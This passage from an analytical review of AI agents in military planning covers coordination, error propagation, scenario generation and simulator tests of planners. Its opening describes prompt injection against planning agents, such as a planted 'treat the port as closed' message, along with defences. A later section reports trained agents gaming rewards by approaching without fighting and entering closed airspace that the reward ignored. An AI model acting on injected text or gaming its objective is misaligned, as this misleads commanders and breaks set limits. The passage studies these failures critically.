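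Much of the proposal deals with attacks on the agents. One threat is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that a model reads. An intercepted message might say "treat the port as closed", and a badly protected agent could act on it. Braga and colleagues cite tests of messages between agents in which some attacks succeeded every time when the system lacked adequate safeguards. They want each instruction to come from an authenticated source in the chain of command, and they want to prevent outside data from changing how an agent handles trusted sources. The system would also verify the identity of other agents and flag any drift from the authorised task.

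They suggest building a prototype from existing agent software and open models, such as Llama or Mistral, on Brazilian servers. A simulated joint exercise would then measure five things:

- how much sooner the commander receives options than with the present, human-only process
- how closely the recommendations match courses of action written by experts
- what share of recommendations come with a complete trail of evidence
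- how well the system resists prompt injection and detects drift from its task
- how often people override it, and how long they take to approve its recommendations

Few published designs come with such a specific test plan, but two of the measures could mislead. Scoring agents by their match with experts would penalise them for finding good options that the experts missed, even though finding such options is one of the main reasons to use agents. Officers could instead rate all the plans without knowing who or what wrote them. A low override rate could mean either that the advice was good or that nobody checked it carefully.

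### An evacuation as a coordination problem

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. When activities compete for a limited resource, someone can allocate it by priority, budget or bidding. When one activity must finish before another starts, people need a sequence and a way to report progress. Activities that must happen together need a common schedule.

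A fictional evacuation has all of these dependencies. Suppose 1,200 civilians have to leave an island in one day, half by sea and half by air, under these limits:

- **Land:** Troops land at the airfield at 06:00, drive for an hour to the port and need two hours to secure it.
- **Sea:** The tide lets the ship use the harbour from 10:00 to 12:00, and again from 22:25 to 00:25. Boarding 600 people takes 90 minutes.
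- **Air:** The runway handles one aircraft an hour and closes at 19:00 because it has no lights. Each evacuation flight carries 100 people. The airfield has fuel for six of these flights, and any more has to come through the port's pumps.
- **Space:** Satellites link the island with headquarters from 09:30 to 12:30, and again from 21:30 to 23:00.
- **Cyberspace:** Once the troops hold the port, a cyber team needs 45 minutes to protect its control systems, which also run the fuel pumps. The island's government has let the team work until 13:00.

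In the original plan, the cyber team is ready at 09:45, the ship boards its passengers from 10:00 to 11:30, and the last flight leaves by 13:00. Then a broken-down airliner blocks the runway, and the troops land 90 minutes late. The plan has only 45 minutes to spare, 15 before the ship arrives and 30 between the end of boarding and the turn of the tide. Boarding can't start until 11:15, which leaves time to board 300 people. The commander could send the ship away half full and fly the rest out, or hold it until the night tide.

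| Domain | Original plan | Ship leaves half full | Ship waits for the night tide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Hold the port from 09:00 to 11:30 | Hold it from 10:30, then escort 300 people to the airfield | Hold it from 10:30 to midnight and shelter 600 people |
| Sea | Board 600 people, 10:00 to 11:30 | Board 300, 11:15 to 12:00 | Board 600, 22:25 to 23:55 |
| Air | Six flights, 07:00 to 13:00 | Nine flights, 08:30 to 17:30 | Six flights, 08:30 to 14:30 |
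| Space | Link covers all of the boarding | Link ends at 12:30, probably with the convoy still on the road | Link ends 55 minutes before boarding does |
| Cyberspace | Protect the port until the ship leaves | Get permission to protect the fuel pumps after 13:00 | Get permission to protect the port until midnight |

A plan could fail even if every specialist agent is right about its own domain. A naval agent could correctly report that the ship can take all 600 people on the night tide. A cyber agent that still has the original permission could correctly report that its work ends at 13:00. A plan based on both reports would leave the port's systems unprotected throughout the boarding.

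A scheduling program can find this conflict if the coordinating agent gives it each dependency as an explicit rule, such as "boarding starts at least 45 minutes after the port is secure". The program could also calculate that nine flights would finish 90 minutes before the runway closes. A commander would still have to decide whether to risk an afternoon convoy or a night in the port.

Planners can prepare for such a delay. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine for evacuating civilians, *JDP 3-51*, advises military and civilian planners to agree on decision points and on what should follow from each. On the fictional island, 06:45 is an obvious decision point, because a full load will miss the morning tide if the troops have not landed by then. In that case, headquarters could immediately ask for buses and a longer cyber permission, over four hours before the late boarding begins.

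Real evacuations also depend on people and governments that planners don't control. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that many people put off leaving until they are in clear danger, so 1,200 passengers could quickly become 2,000. It also expects fierce competition for commercial transport. Several countries may set up a coordination cell to share ships and aircraft, but each keeps its own chain of command. During the 2011 evacuation of Libya, 16 countries sent representatives to a cell in Malta. British military transport carried 458 British nationals and 1,170 from partner countries, while partners' transport carried another 202 Britons. An AI agent in such a cell could find empty seats on another country's ship, but that country would have to agree to give them up.

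Five domain agents have 10 pairwise links (5 × 4 ÷ 2), and a sixth agent would raise the number to 15. Sending all messages through a coordinating agent reduces the five agents' links to five, but the coordinator still has to check 10 pairs of plans for conflicts. Checking pairs can also miss conflicts that involve three plans. If a port has enough fuel for any two of a ship, an aircraft and a group of buses, but not all three, every pair will pass the check even though the full plan is impossible.

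### How errors add up

Suppose a plan takes 20 dependent steps, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A validator that catches and corrects 80% of errors without introducing new ones would cut the error rate for each step from 2% to 0.4%, raising the chance of a fully correct plan to 0.996²⁰, or about 92%. With 50 steps, the figures would be 36% without the validator and 82% with it.

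In this model, raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without an error, from about 34 to about 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) sets out the same relationship, which assumes that accuracy stays constant and that errors are independent. In its experiments, however, models' accuracy changed during long tasks, and models sometimes corrected their own mistakes.

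Independence means that an error in one step doesn't make an error in another more or less likely. Shared data breaks this assumption. If someone loads the island's tide table in the wrong time zone, the ship's arrival, the troops' deadline and the request for satellite time will all be wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this kind of failure in agents generally, where later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct and the result can be self-consistent but wrong.

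Dependence between steps can raise or lower the chance of a perfect plan. If each of the 20 steps still has a 2% error rate, the chance that all are right can be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors ever occur in the same plan, to 98%, if they always occur together. Shared data tends to move the figure towards 98%, so fewer plans are bad, but each bad plan is likely to be wrong in many places. *The Horizon Gap* calls independent errors a useful starting model rather than a confirmed law. It cites a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered.

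Dependence between the planner and the validator is more clearly harmful. If both use the same incorrect tide table, the validator will approve the wrong schedule. Assuming errors in different steps are still independent, if shared data and assumptions cut the validator's catch rate from 80% to 50%, the chance of a correct 20-step plan falls from 92% to about 82%. If the validator misses every error, the chance falls to 67%, the same as with no validator.

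A shared model can have the same effect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ measures how strongly their errors are correlated. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the models are wrong at the same time in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 5% of cases if the better model is wrong only when the other is too.

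Buying the validator from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal states and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

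These tests used factual claims and exam questions, so the exact figures may not apply to military plans. Diversity does help with some kinds of checking. *The Horizon Gap* reports an experiment on monitoring AI systems in which three different monitors did 2.4 times as well as three copies of the same one. It also cites evidence that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside information do not reliably improve it and can make it worse. For a planning validator, a separate source of facts is probably more useful than a second model. For example, a call to the harbour master would reveal that the tide table was wrong, an error that another model reading the same file would probably miss.

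## Generating scenarios for training, wargames and plans

Before a simulator or validator can test a plan, somebody has to write the situation in which the plan will unfold. Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, describe how a small team at the US Army University does this by hand for officers' courses:

1. The writers start with what students need to practise, such as a river crossing, and choose the size and type of formation that the students will command.
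2. They build the friendly force around that formation, including two levels of command above it, two below and the units alongside.
3. They design an enemy force whose actions will make the students use the intended skills.
4. They search for terrain that suits both forces, with a river if the exercise needs one.
5. They write the "road to war", a plausible series of events that explains why the two sides are fighting there.
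6. They turn all this into orders, intelligence summaries, map overlays and simulator files.

The work is slow because each step limits the next. If the only suitable river has no room for the enemy division, the writers have to change the force or the river, and then every document that mentions either. Writing the road to war can take several attempts, and new doctrine or equipment means more revisions.

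A computer simulation also needs every unit, weapon and position entered in its own format. AFSIM, a simulator widely used in the US defence community, often takes a team of specialists a month or more to set up, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025). Kelly Diaz, a manager at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), took a week's training in AFSIM and said, "I still can't do anything in it."

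### The Southern California and Army University system

Hans and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the Army University's staff college divide a scenario into blocks of information, such as the backstory, the terrain, and each unit's purpose and its positions over time. A graph records which blocks depend on which. Because operations orders have a standard layout, the team can also link each paragraph of an order to the blocks that supply its facts. The US Army sponsored the project.

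The team gives each block a colour for the amount of human work it needs:

- **Green:** the language model writes the block alone, provided the earlier blocks are correct.
- **Orange:** the model drafts the block and an expert checks it.
- **Purple:** an expert makes the creative or subjective choices, and the model suggests options.

An orchestrator agent alternates between working out what information it needs and requesting it from helper agents, each of which answers from one part of the scenario data. All the agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but the design would work with other models.

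Maps caused the most trouble. When the team described terrain in words, the models confused directions and misjudged where places were in relation to one another. Full maps contained too much irrelevant detail. The map helper therefore draws a simplified picture with only the units, obstacles and routes relevant to the current question. It also turns the terrain into a network of waypoints, offers several routes and marks how far along a route a unit has travelled.

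The team tried the system on two blocks of Pacific Pugilist, an existing scenario about an offensive. The first, an orange block, was each unit's position over time. To estimate where a division will be on day three of a five-day move, the orchestrator looks up the division's task and last known position, and checks whether any event would change its orders. It then infers a destination, chooses a route from the map and estimates how far along that route the division will be. It may pick a longer route to avoid ground that suits an ambush, and can repeat a step if the result looks inconsistent.

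The second block was the part of the corps's operations order that describes how its units will move and fight. The orchestrator combined the units' tasks and predicted positions with the map and the planned responses to events. The team had marked this block green, so in normal use no expert would have to check it.

### How the generated order compares with a human one

Hans and colleagues print the generated text beside a human expert's version. The generated text is fluent and uses the right kinds of terms, but the two orders describe different operations. In the expert's version, the corps attacks east across a series of map lines named Apple, Banana, Cherry, Date, Fig and Grape.

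| Unit | Human expert's order | Generated order |
|---|---|---|
| 25th Infantry Division | Attacks from Apple, crosses a river at Banana and seizes two objectives at Date | Moves to positions west of Apple to help with the seizure of the objectives; no river crossing |
| British 3rd Division | Attacks from Banana to Date and seizes a third objective | Occupies attack positions at Fig, beyond Date; third objective missing |
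| 1st Armored Division | Starts moving around day 16, to pass through the other divisions around day 18 | Starts moving, with no dates; also fights an enemy unit that the human order gives to the British |

Some of these differences could be reasonable alternatives, but the first would spoil the exercise, because the students play the staff of the 25th Infantry Division and the generated order omits their instruction to cross the river.

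The team claims the system performs particularly well on this kind of text. One member, Matthew Green, leads the staff college's scenario writers, so the team had the expertise to judge it. But they report no scores, outside raters or measurements of time saved, and one printed example isn't enough to tell how often the system makes mistakes. On this evidence, the block should be orange. Its text depends on predicted positions, which the team says need checking, and the misplaced British division may be an error carried over from those predictions.

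In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay about the project, Ustun (2025) acknowledges that models still struggle with exact coordinates and sometimes confuse directions in images. The team is developing agents to evaluate the output. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably make fewer of these errors.

### A framework for the Next Generation Threat System

The Next Generation Threat System simulates friendly and enemy forces so that US aircrews can practise against them. Dupree, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Models, Agents and Tools for Multimodal Training Scenario Generation*, present ForceGen, a framework for writing its scenarios. Most of the team work for Aptima, a company that develops training technology, and two work at an Air Force training centre. ForceGen does three jobs:

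- **Retrieval:** It searches 11,237 of the training centre's briefings, spreadsheets and other documents for passages close in meaning to the user's request. It then reranks the results and filters them by how well they comply with doctrine.
- **Summary:** A model that can read images summarises whole slides, because an arrow on a slide may show a movement that the text never mentions. Other models describe pieces of scenario files in plain English.
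- **Generation:** A language model uses the retrieved examples to write a new scenario in XML, a text format with labelled fields that simulation software can read.

ForceGen has a model divide scenario files by finding the blocks that must stay together. Cutting the files at fixed lengths could separate an F-16 from its weapons, and a model given a whole file invented fields and wrote broken code. In a test, ForceGen's model found the boundaries in all 11 files, six of which were real. It was less reliable at separating useful scenario data from boilerplate. At the most detailed level of the real files, 84% of the blocks it selected were correct, and it found 74% of the blocks it should have selected.

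The generation test was much easier. The team used five simple, made-up files and asked the model for an air battle over the Bay of Biscay. The prompt already listed the position and weapons of all seven aircraft and ships. The model put these details into the right format, which is useful clerical work, but it didn't have to design anything. The team then plotted the result on a chart instead of running it in the simulator.

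Dupree and colleagues say that ForceGen could cut the time needed to create a scenario from more than 200 expert hours to ten minutes, but they give no timed trial to support this. They also acknowledge that their evaluation relied mainly on experts' opinions, without standard measures of realism or training value, and that language models struggle to write precise XML.

### Four tests of a scenario's quality

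A scenario can do well on one kind of quality and badly on another, so a single rating of "realism" hides a lot.

| Test | Example of a failure | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | An order sends troops over a bridge that the backstory has already destroyed | Compare every document with one master record |
| Agreement with doctrine | A bomber with cruise missiles starts 14 km from a destroyer armed with anti-aircraft missiles | Ask people who know that kind of operation |
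| Physical feasibility | A convoy drives 300 km of mountain track in two hours | Run the scenario in a simulator |
| Variety | Twenty scenarios differ only in weather and place names | Compare the scenarios with one another |

The bomber comes from the Bay of Biscay prompt. The file is correctly formatted and its facts are consistent, but the bomber doesn't use the main advantage of cruise missiles, which is their long range.

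**Internal consistency** is the easiest of the four to build in. *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes exercises for staff of security operations centres, who watch networks for attacks. One file defines the incident, and ordinary software generates the alerts, timeline and assessment from it. The language model writes only selected text, such as an alert's description, and the file supplies the alert's technical details. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) cites a military method that similarly uses a knowledge graph, a structured record of facts and how they relate, to guide what a model writes.

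Checking **agreement with doctrine** is harder to automate. A program can check that an order has all its required sections, but deciding whether an attack makes tactical sense takes expertise. An enemy that always follows its doctrine may also be a poor opponent to train against.

The best evidence on feasibility comes from cyber exercises, because software can build the whole network and test whether it works. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) uses a language model to propose the exercise, but leaves ordinary code to determine whether its parts exist. The code matches each part to installed software, rejects circular dependencies between steps, then starts the network and checks it. With this system, a small open model and a leading one each produced a buildable network for all 50 test requests. When a leading model generated the networks directly, it succeeded on 41, even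 with detailed guidance. In a separate test, all 226 fixed scenarios passed the checks after deployment.

Those results show that the exercises run, but they don't show whether students learn from them. The system also accepts only parts in its catalogue, which held 294 packages of vulnerable software and 85 generators of challenge materials. Users can add more, but until they do, an attack that needs a missing part will fail the feasibility check, however realistic it is. The check can therefore limit the variety of scenarios.

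### Why plausible scenarios can miss the surprising case

Generated scenarios can end up resembling one another even when each step in producing them is sensible. Language models tend to write what is typical of the text they learned from. Retrieval reinforces this tendency by supplying past examples, and Dupree and colleagues warn that ForceGen's scenarios may have the same gaps as the training centre's documents. Reviewers may then narrow the range further by removing whatever looks unrealistic.

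Suppose a certain surprise occurs in one of every 100 real conflicts. If a model included it in scenarios at the same rate, a set of 300 would have only a 5% chance of omitting it (0.99³⁰⁰). If the model included it in one of every 10,000 scenarios, that chance would be 97%. Generating more scenarios is an inefficient way to fix this, and it doesn't help if the model never produces the surprise.

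*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversaries don't always behave logically and that language models can produce unforeseen scenarios worth training on. APL has seen strange results in SAGE, its system in which language models play the participants in a policy wargame. Breaking Defense reported that James Miller, an assistant director at APL, told a wargaming conference that games without people currently tend to "go off the rails", but argued that the odd outcomes can still give people ideas. Someone has to check whether a strange result reflects a neglected possibility or the model's failure to keep track of earlier turns.

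A more direct way to look for surprises is to start from the plan's assumptions. The island evacuation in the previous section assumes a clear runway, working fuel pumps and a cooperative government. An agent could write one scenario for each assumption that might fail, then one for each pair that might fail together. Ten assumptions would give 10 single failures and 45 pairs, few enough for a staff to review. The method still misses assumptions that nobody thinks to list. For example, a planner who simply assumes that invading troops wear insignia would not ask for a scenario like Crimea in 2014.

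### One model for the scenario, the enemy and the plan

Language models can now take almost every role in a wargame. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, in which AI, people or both can handle each stage from preparing the scenario to analysing the game. SAGE can play the leaders on both sides, their staffs and the umpire. APL planned to open a laboratory in 2026 where AI agents would act as advisers or enemy leaders, according to Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025).

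Using AI to generate scenarios saves a lot of labour, but a plan can look better than it is if the same model writes the scenario, drafts the plan and plays the enemy. For example, a model might wrongly treat a mountain track as almost impassable and draft a plan that puts nearly all the defenders on the coastal road. The plan might work 90% of the time if the enemy takes the road but only 20% of the time if it takes the track, which the same model would rarely choose when playing the enemy.

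| | Enemy takes the track | Road-only plan succeeds | Plan guarding both routes succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real enemy | 40% of the time | 62% | 75% |
| Enemy played by the same model | 5% of the time | 87% | 75% |

The wargame ranks the worse plan first because the mistake that weakens the plan also inflates its score. Playing the game a thousand times would shrink the margin of error to about two percentage points without correcting the score, so the staff would only become more confident in the wrong answer.

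A detailed simulator solves part of the problem. *IFPV* criticises earlier studies that used language models as players or validators without closely connecting them to such a simulator. Its own simulator calculates movement, weapon range, hits and damage, so the language model doesn't decide whether an attack succeeds. But marking the track as passable in the simulator won't help if the model playing the enemy never tries to use it. Using another company's model may not help much either, because different models often make the same mistakes.

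It would be safer to have people choose some of the enemy's moves based on current intelligence, and to withhold several scenarios from the agent that writes the plan. Staffs could also test each plan against the enemy action that would damage it most, however low a probability the model assigns to that action.

### The claim that set-up falls from weeks to hours

Scale AI is building planning agents for Thunderforge, a US military programme. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America, repeats the claim that agents can finish a simulation scenario in hours, when it traditionally takes weeks of specialist coding. The claim looks like marketing rather than independent reporting. The summary credits Breaking Defense, but it also describes a new Scale AI eBook on the same subject, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which Defense One's download page labels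 as sponsored by the company. The 36% in the title refers to mission analysis, so it doesn't support the claim about setting up simulations.

Scale AI's white paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) says agents could let planners validate courses of action "in hours or days rather than weeks or months". According to the paper, specialists now load data into a simulator and interpret the results, and staffs in a crisis often abandon this modelling first because it takes too long. With agents, a planner would type a request in plain English, and the agents would run the simulator and summarise the results.

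The closest outside support comes from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), whose GenWar system connects a chatbot to the simulator AFSIM. The chatbot turns plain-English requests into simulator inputs, and AFSIM rejects any that make no sense. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) gives both a time the team hoped to achieve and one it had already achieved. According to APL's web page *Generative Wargaming*, GenWar can build and run wargames "in days instead of months".

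| Source | Task | Time before | Time with AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Media Monitor* | Build a simulation scenario | Weeks | Hours | Claim that appears to come from the vendor |
| Breaking Defense | Turn a request into AFSIM inputs | A month or more | Minutes | Developers' account of GenWar |
| Johns Hopkins APL | Plan and run a wargame | Months | A few days | Developers' hope |
| Johns Hopkins APL | Get a new scenario running | Not given | Under two weeks | Developers' demonstration |
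| Dupree and colleagues | Create a training scenario | Over 200 expert hours | Ten minutes | Developers' projection |

These accounts make it believable that agents could save a lot of time, but every figure comes from people who are building such a system, and the tasks differ. None of the sources outside Scale AI reports a timed trial in which specialists and agents set up the same scenario. The only time APL says it has demonstrated, under two weeks, is much longer than hours, though it dates from March 2025 and the tools have probably improved since.

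The claim is most credible for translation, when people have already designed the scenario and the simulator contains the right weapons and terrain. Suppose a scenario takes 120 hours to design and check and 80 hours to code. Agents that did all the coding instantly would still leave 120 hours of work, or three working weeks for one person. To cut the total to hours, agents would also have to do most of the design and checking. The order that left out the river crossing is a reason to keep an expert involved in that work.

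## Tests of planning agents in simulators

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested language-model planners by running their plans in simulators, mostly of small battles, and scoring each outcome with a formula. The results depend heavily on the opponent and the formula.

### COA-GPT and an earlier experiment

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory used OpenAI's then-current GPT-4 models to plan a river crossing. The prompt contained the mission, excerpts from doctrine, a description of the terrain, and the position of every unit on both sides. Some versions also received a map image. Within seconds, the model returned a named plan with a short explanation and one command for each friendly unit. A person could then comment in plain English and get a revised plan.

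To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every plan the same two rounds of comments. In one round they told the model which enemy unit the friendly aircraft should engage, and in the other they told it how to divide the rest of the force. These comments contained much of a good plan for this map. The higher scores that followed therefore show that the model could follow instructions, but not that a commander's ordinary feedback would help as much.

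The test took place in a modified version of StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. A plan gained ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten points for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times.

Even without feedback, the text-only version had a higher average score than the reinforcement-learning programs, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version with feedback scored 3.4% below a human expert who played 15 games. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because the expert and the other programs could issue new commands throughout the game, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start.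 The scoring formula also did little to discourage losses, because a unit that crossed a bridge and was then destroyed had no net effect on the score.

The 50 runs are weaker evidence than they seem. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so repeated runs of one plan turn out much the same, and each average depends largely on five plans. The enemy was also simple, defending fixed positions and flying a set patrol, and every run used the same map.

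An earlier experiment at Nanjing University, *Self Generated Wargame AI* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2023), shows how much the choice of score matters. A strategic agent running on GPT-4 assigned tasks to tactical agents running on GPT-3.5, and revised its plan until they stopped objecting. In a race to a control point, the system scored 9,106 for reaching the goal, almost the same as the best reinforcement-learning program's 9,102. With an expert's notes added to the prompt, its goal score rose to 10,504, but its survival score became the lowest of the six methods tested.

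### How IFPV writes and tests a plan

COA-GPT gave the whole job to one model. *IFPV*, which a team at Zhengzhou University in China published in May 2026, divides it among four agents:

1. **Pathfinder** proposes several routes that fit the commander's intent and avoid known threats.
2. **Analyst** makes a quick forecast for each route, estimating the chance of success, the likely losses and the time needed.
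3. **Planner** uses the routes and forecasts to write a timed list of actions for every aircraft.
4. **Validator** applies fixed rules on resources, timing and logic, and returns any errors to Planner for repair.

A simulator runs the finished plan. Aircraft try to destroy a defended command centre on a two-dimensional map, following the plan exactly while the opponent reacts. The result therefore measures the plan, not anyone's skill at changing it. Each run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, so the test covers a brief engagement rather than a campaign.

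Simulated enemies often follow a fixed script. The Zhengzhou team instead trained a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, on simulator records to predict where units would go next. Researchers call such a predictor a world model. The simulated opponent uses the model's predictions to direct the defence. Training gave more weight to errors about the most important aircraft, so the model learned to follow those aircraft most closely. Its average position error was 0.18 on a 260-by-160 map, compared with 0.95 for the best of seven general-purpose models.

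After repeated runs, the software combines the success rate, losses, ammunition used and any departure from the planned routes into one score, then ranks the candidate plans.

### What IFPV's percentages measure

The team reports that its system raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7% compared with one language model that wrote the whole plan in a single step. Both figures are relative changes, not percentage points.

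| Average result | Single-step planner | Four agents | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that succeeded | 72% | 86% | 14 points | +19.4% |
| Aircraft lost per run | 2.28 | 1.33 | 0.95 | −41.7% |
| Missiles launched per run | 12.00 | 9.80 | 2.20 | −18.3% |
| Seconds to destroy the target | 11.15 | 12.21 | 1.06 | +9.5% |

The "cost" in the 41.7% figure is aircraft lost. Ammunition use also fell, but by less, and the missions took slightly longer.

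According to the paper's appendix, the simulator ran each plan 100 times with different random seeds. If both success rates come from 100 runs, the 14-point gain has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the real advantage could be anywhere from 3 to 25 points. Some of the paper's other results, such as a success rate of 1.33%, can't come from exactly 100 runs, because 1.33% of 100 isn't a whole number. The team may have pooled several plans or changed the number of runs.

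Both gains also come from tests against the weaker, rule-based opponent, which the paper labels "No_Brain". The team used it to keep changes in the opponent's behaviour from affecting the comparison. Against the stronger, predicting opponent, the four agents' plans succeeded in 61% of runs, averaged over an easy and a difficult setting, compared with about 49% each for plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. However, Gemini's plans lost slightly fewer aircraft, 0.75 per run compared with 0.84 for the four agents' plans.

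The researchers also removed one agent at a time. The success rate fell from 86% to 77% without Analyst, to 73% without Planner and to 65% without Pathfinder. The single model achieved 72%, so an incomplete team of agents can do worse than one model. The gain therefore seems to depend on how *IFPV* divides the work and not simply on the number of agents.

The third headline figure is a 31.8% increase in the average "suppression rate" compared with a rule-based validator. "Validator" here means the simulated opponent, not the agent that checks for errors. The suppression rate is the share of runs in which a plan fails, so a higher rate means a tougher test rather than a better plan.

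The paper doesn't show how the team calculated 31.8%, and its tables give other answers:

| Comparison | Failures against the rule-based opponent | Failures against the predicting opponent | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans from four general models, two difficulty levels | 66.2% | 71.5% | 5.3 points | +8% |
| Seven selected plans | 28.9% | 40.0% | 11 points | +39% |

The 31.8% is probably also a relative change, because no entry in either comparison rises by as much as 31.8 points. The predicting opponent seems tougher on average, but the tables don't show how much tougher.

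A more sophisticated opponent didn't always make the test harder. One plan succeeded in 62% of runs against an opponent with no predictor, but in 90% against an opponent whose predictor was trained without the extra weight on important aircraft. The team suggests that decoys misled this version of the predictor. Chance may also have contributed, because all seven results for this version are multiples of 10%, so each plan may have been run as few as ten times.

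In one case study, a language model, a human expert and a simulator each ranked seven plans. The expert's order matched the simulator's except that the top two plans were swapped, while the language model placed four of the seven differently from the simulator. One plan that it ranked fourth read well but led to severe losses in the simulator. Asking a model whether a plan looks sound is therefore a poor substitute for running it, though seven plans are too few to show how often the model would be wrong.

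### Opponents that choose among several replies

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) presents COA-Bench, a benchmark in which the enemy can compare several responses before picking one. The paper's subtitle also mentions "COA matching", or pairing forces with the effects a commander wants, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

COA-Bench represents a plan as a chain of actions and gives it a quality score:

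quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

It then compares the friendly side, Blue, with the enemy, Red:

Blue's advantage = (Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2) ÷ 4

A result of 0.5 means the two plans are equally good. The team generated 50 artificial scenarios from five templates, including a maritime interdiction and a humanitarian evacuation. Blue's plan stayed the same in each scenario, while Red either drew one plan at random or took the best of several.

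| Plans Red can choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's advantage | 0.516 | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.479 |

In a separate, simplified combat model, Blue won 46 of 50 scenarios (92%) when Red drew one plan and 41 (82%) when Red chose from eight.

The direction of this result was almost guaranteed, because the best of eight random draws will on average beat a single draw. The game theory is also limited, because the formula scores each side's plan separately and subtracts one score from the other. The same Red plan therefore does best against every Blue plan, and Red can't exploit a particular weakness, such as a supply route that only some Blue plans need.

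Vidra and colleagues also tested a "council", in which five agents proposed Blue plans, others attacked them and the system revised the best two. Blue's advantage was 0.509, but its win rate was still 82%. All the planners in these tests sampled from preset options, and none used a language model. COA-Bench is most useful as what Vidra and colleagues present it as, a tool for evaluation and not a working planner. Researchers could now test a language-model planner on the same scenarios.

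The side a planner plays can matter as much as its opponent's skill. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent built on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu in 16 wargame scenarios. Its average win rate ranged from 5% to 65% across scenarios. Overall, it won about 19% of games against the Red demonstration program and 63% against the Blue one. In one scenario it lost every game against Red and won every game against Blue. The two sides probably had unequal forces or positions, so a fair comparison would have every planner play both. Newer models would probably win more often, but they would need the same test to separate their skill from their side's advantages.

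### When a high score misses the mission

An agent that improves its plans against a simulator learns to raise the score, which may not be the same as carrying out the mission. In an example from *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) used reinforcement learning at the US Army Cyber Institute to train a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad. Training took two and a half to four hours on a desktop computer, within the six-hour limit Corbett had set for a useful planning tool.

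The three training variants with the highest average rewards, from 7.75 to 8.66, destroyed no enemy units. The only variant that destroyed any had an average reward of 2.04. Corbett thinks the programs settled too early on behaviour that was better than its close alternatives but far from the best. The reward scheme suggests that this behaviour was approaching the enemy without fighting. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, and each decision that brought the soldiers closer to it earned 0.002. A run could last 5,000 steps, so with a decision at every step, approaching alone could earn up to 10 points. Corbett plans to start training from the leader's own plan instead of from random movement.

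Agents can also easily break rules that their reward leaves out. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan air missions in a commercial wargame under three limits. Crews had to survive, aircraft had to keep a fuel reserve, and nobody could enter closed airspace. An agent trained only to maximise its reward earned the highest reward but broke a limit in 44% of 3,000 test missions. About three-quarters of these violations were entries into closed airspace, which the reward didn't penalise.

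Bagci and colleagues then tested programs that had to keep their average violation rate at or below 5%. One program broke a limit in 39 of 200 missions in a difficult scenario and in none of the 800 missions in the other four. Its average of 3.9% met the requirement, but its rate in the difficult scenario was 19.5%. A commander who faces that scenario gets no benefit from the program's results in the others. The team's own method first removes any plan that a separate model predicts to be too risky. It was the only learning method that kept its measured violation rate within 5% in every scenario.

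A low violation rate can be misleading too, since a program that always cancels the mission never breaks a limit. The team therefore also counted how often each program declined to act.

Simulators are best suited to this kind of comparison. Every program faced the same 200 variations of each scenario, none used in training, and a mission usually took less than four seconds to simulate. Small samples can't establish that a plan is safe. To show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5% of the time, a tester needs at least 59 runs without a violation (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%), which is more than most headquarters could manage in exercises with people.

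### What the simulated world leaves out

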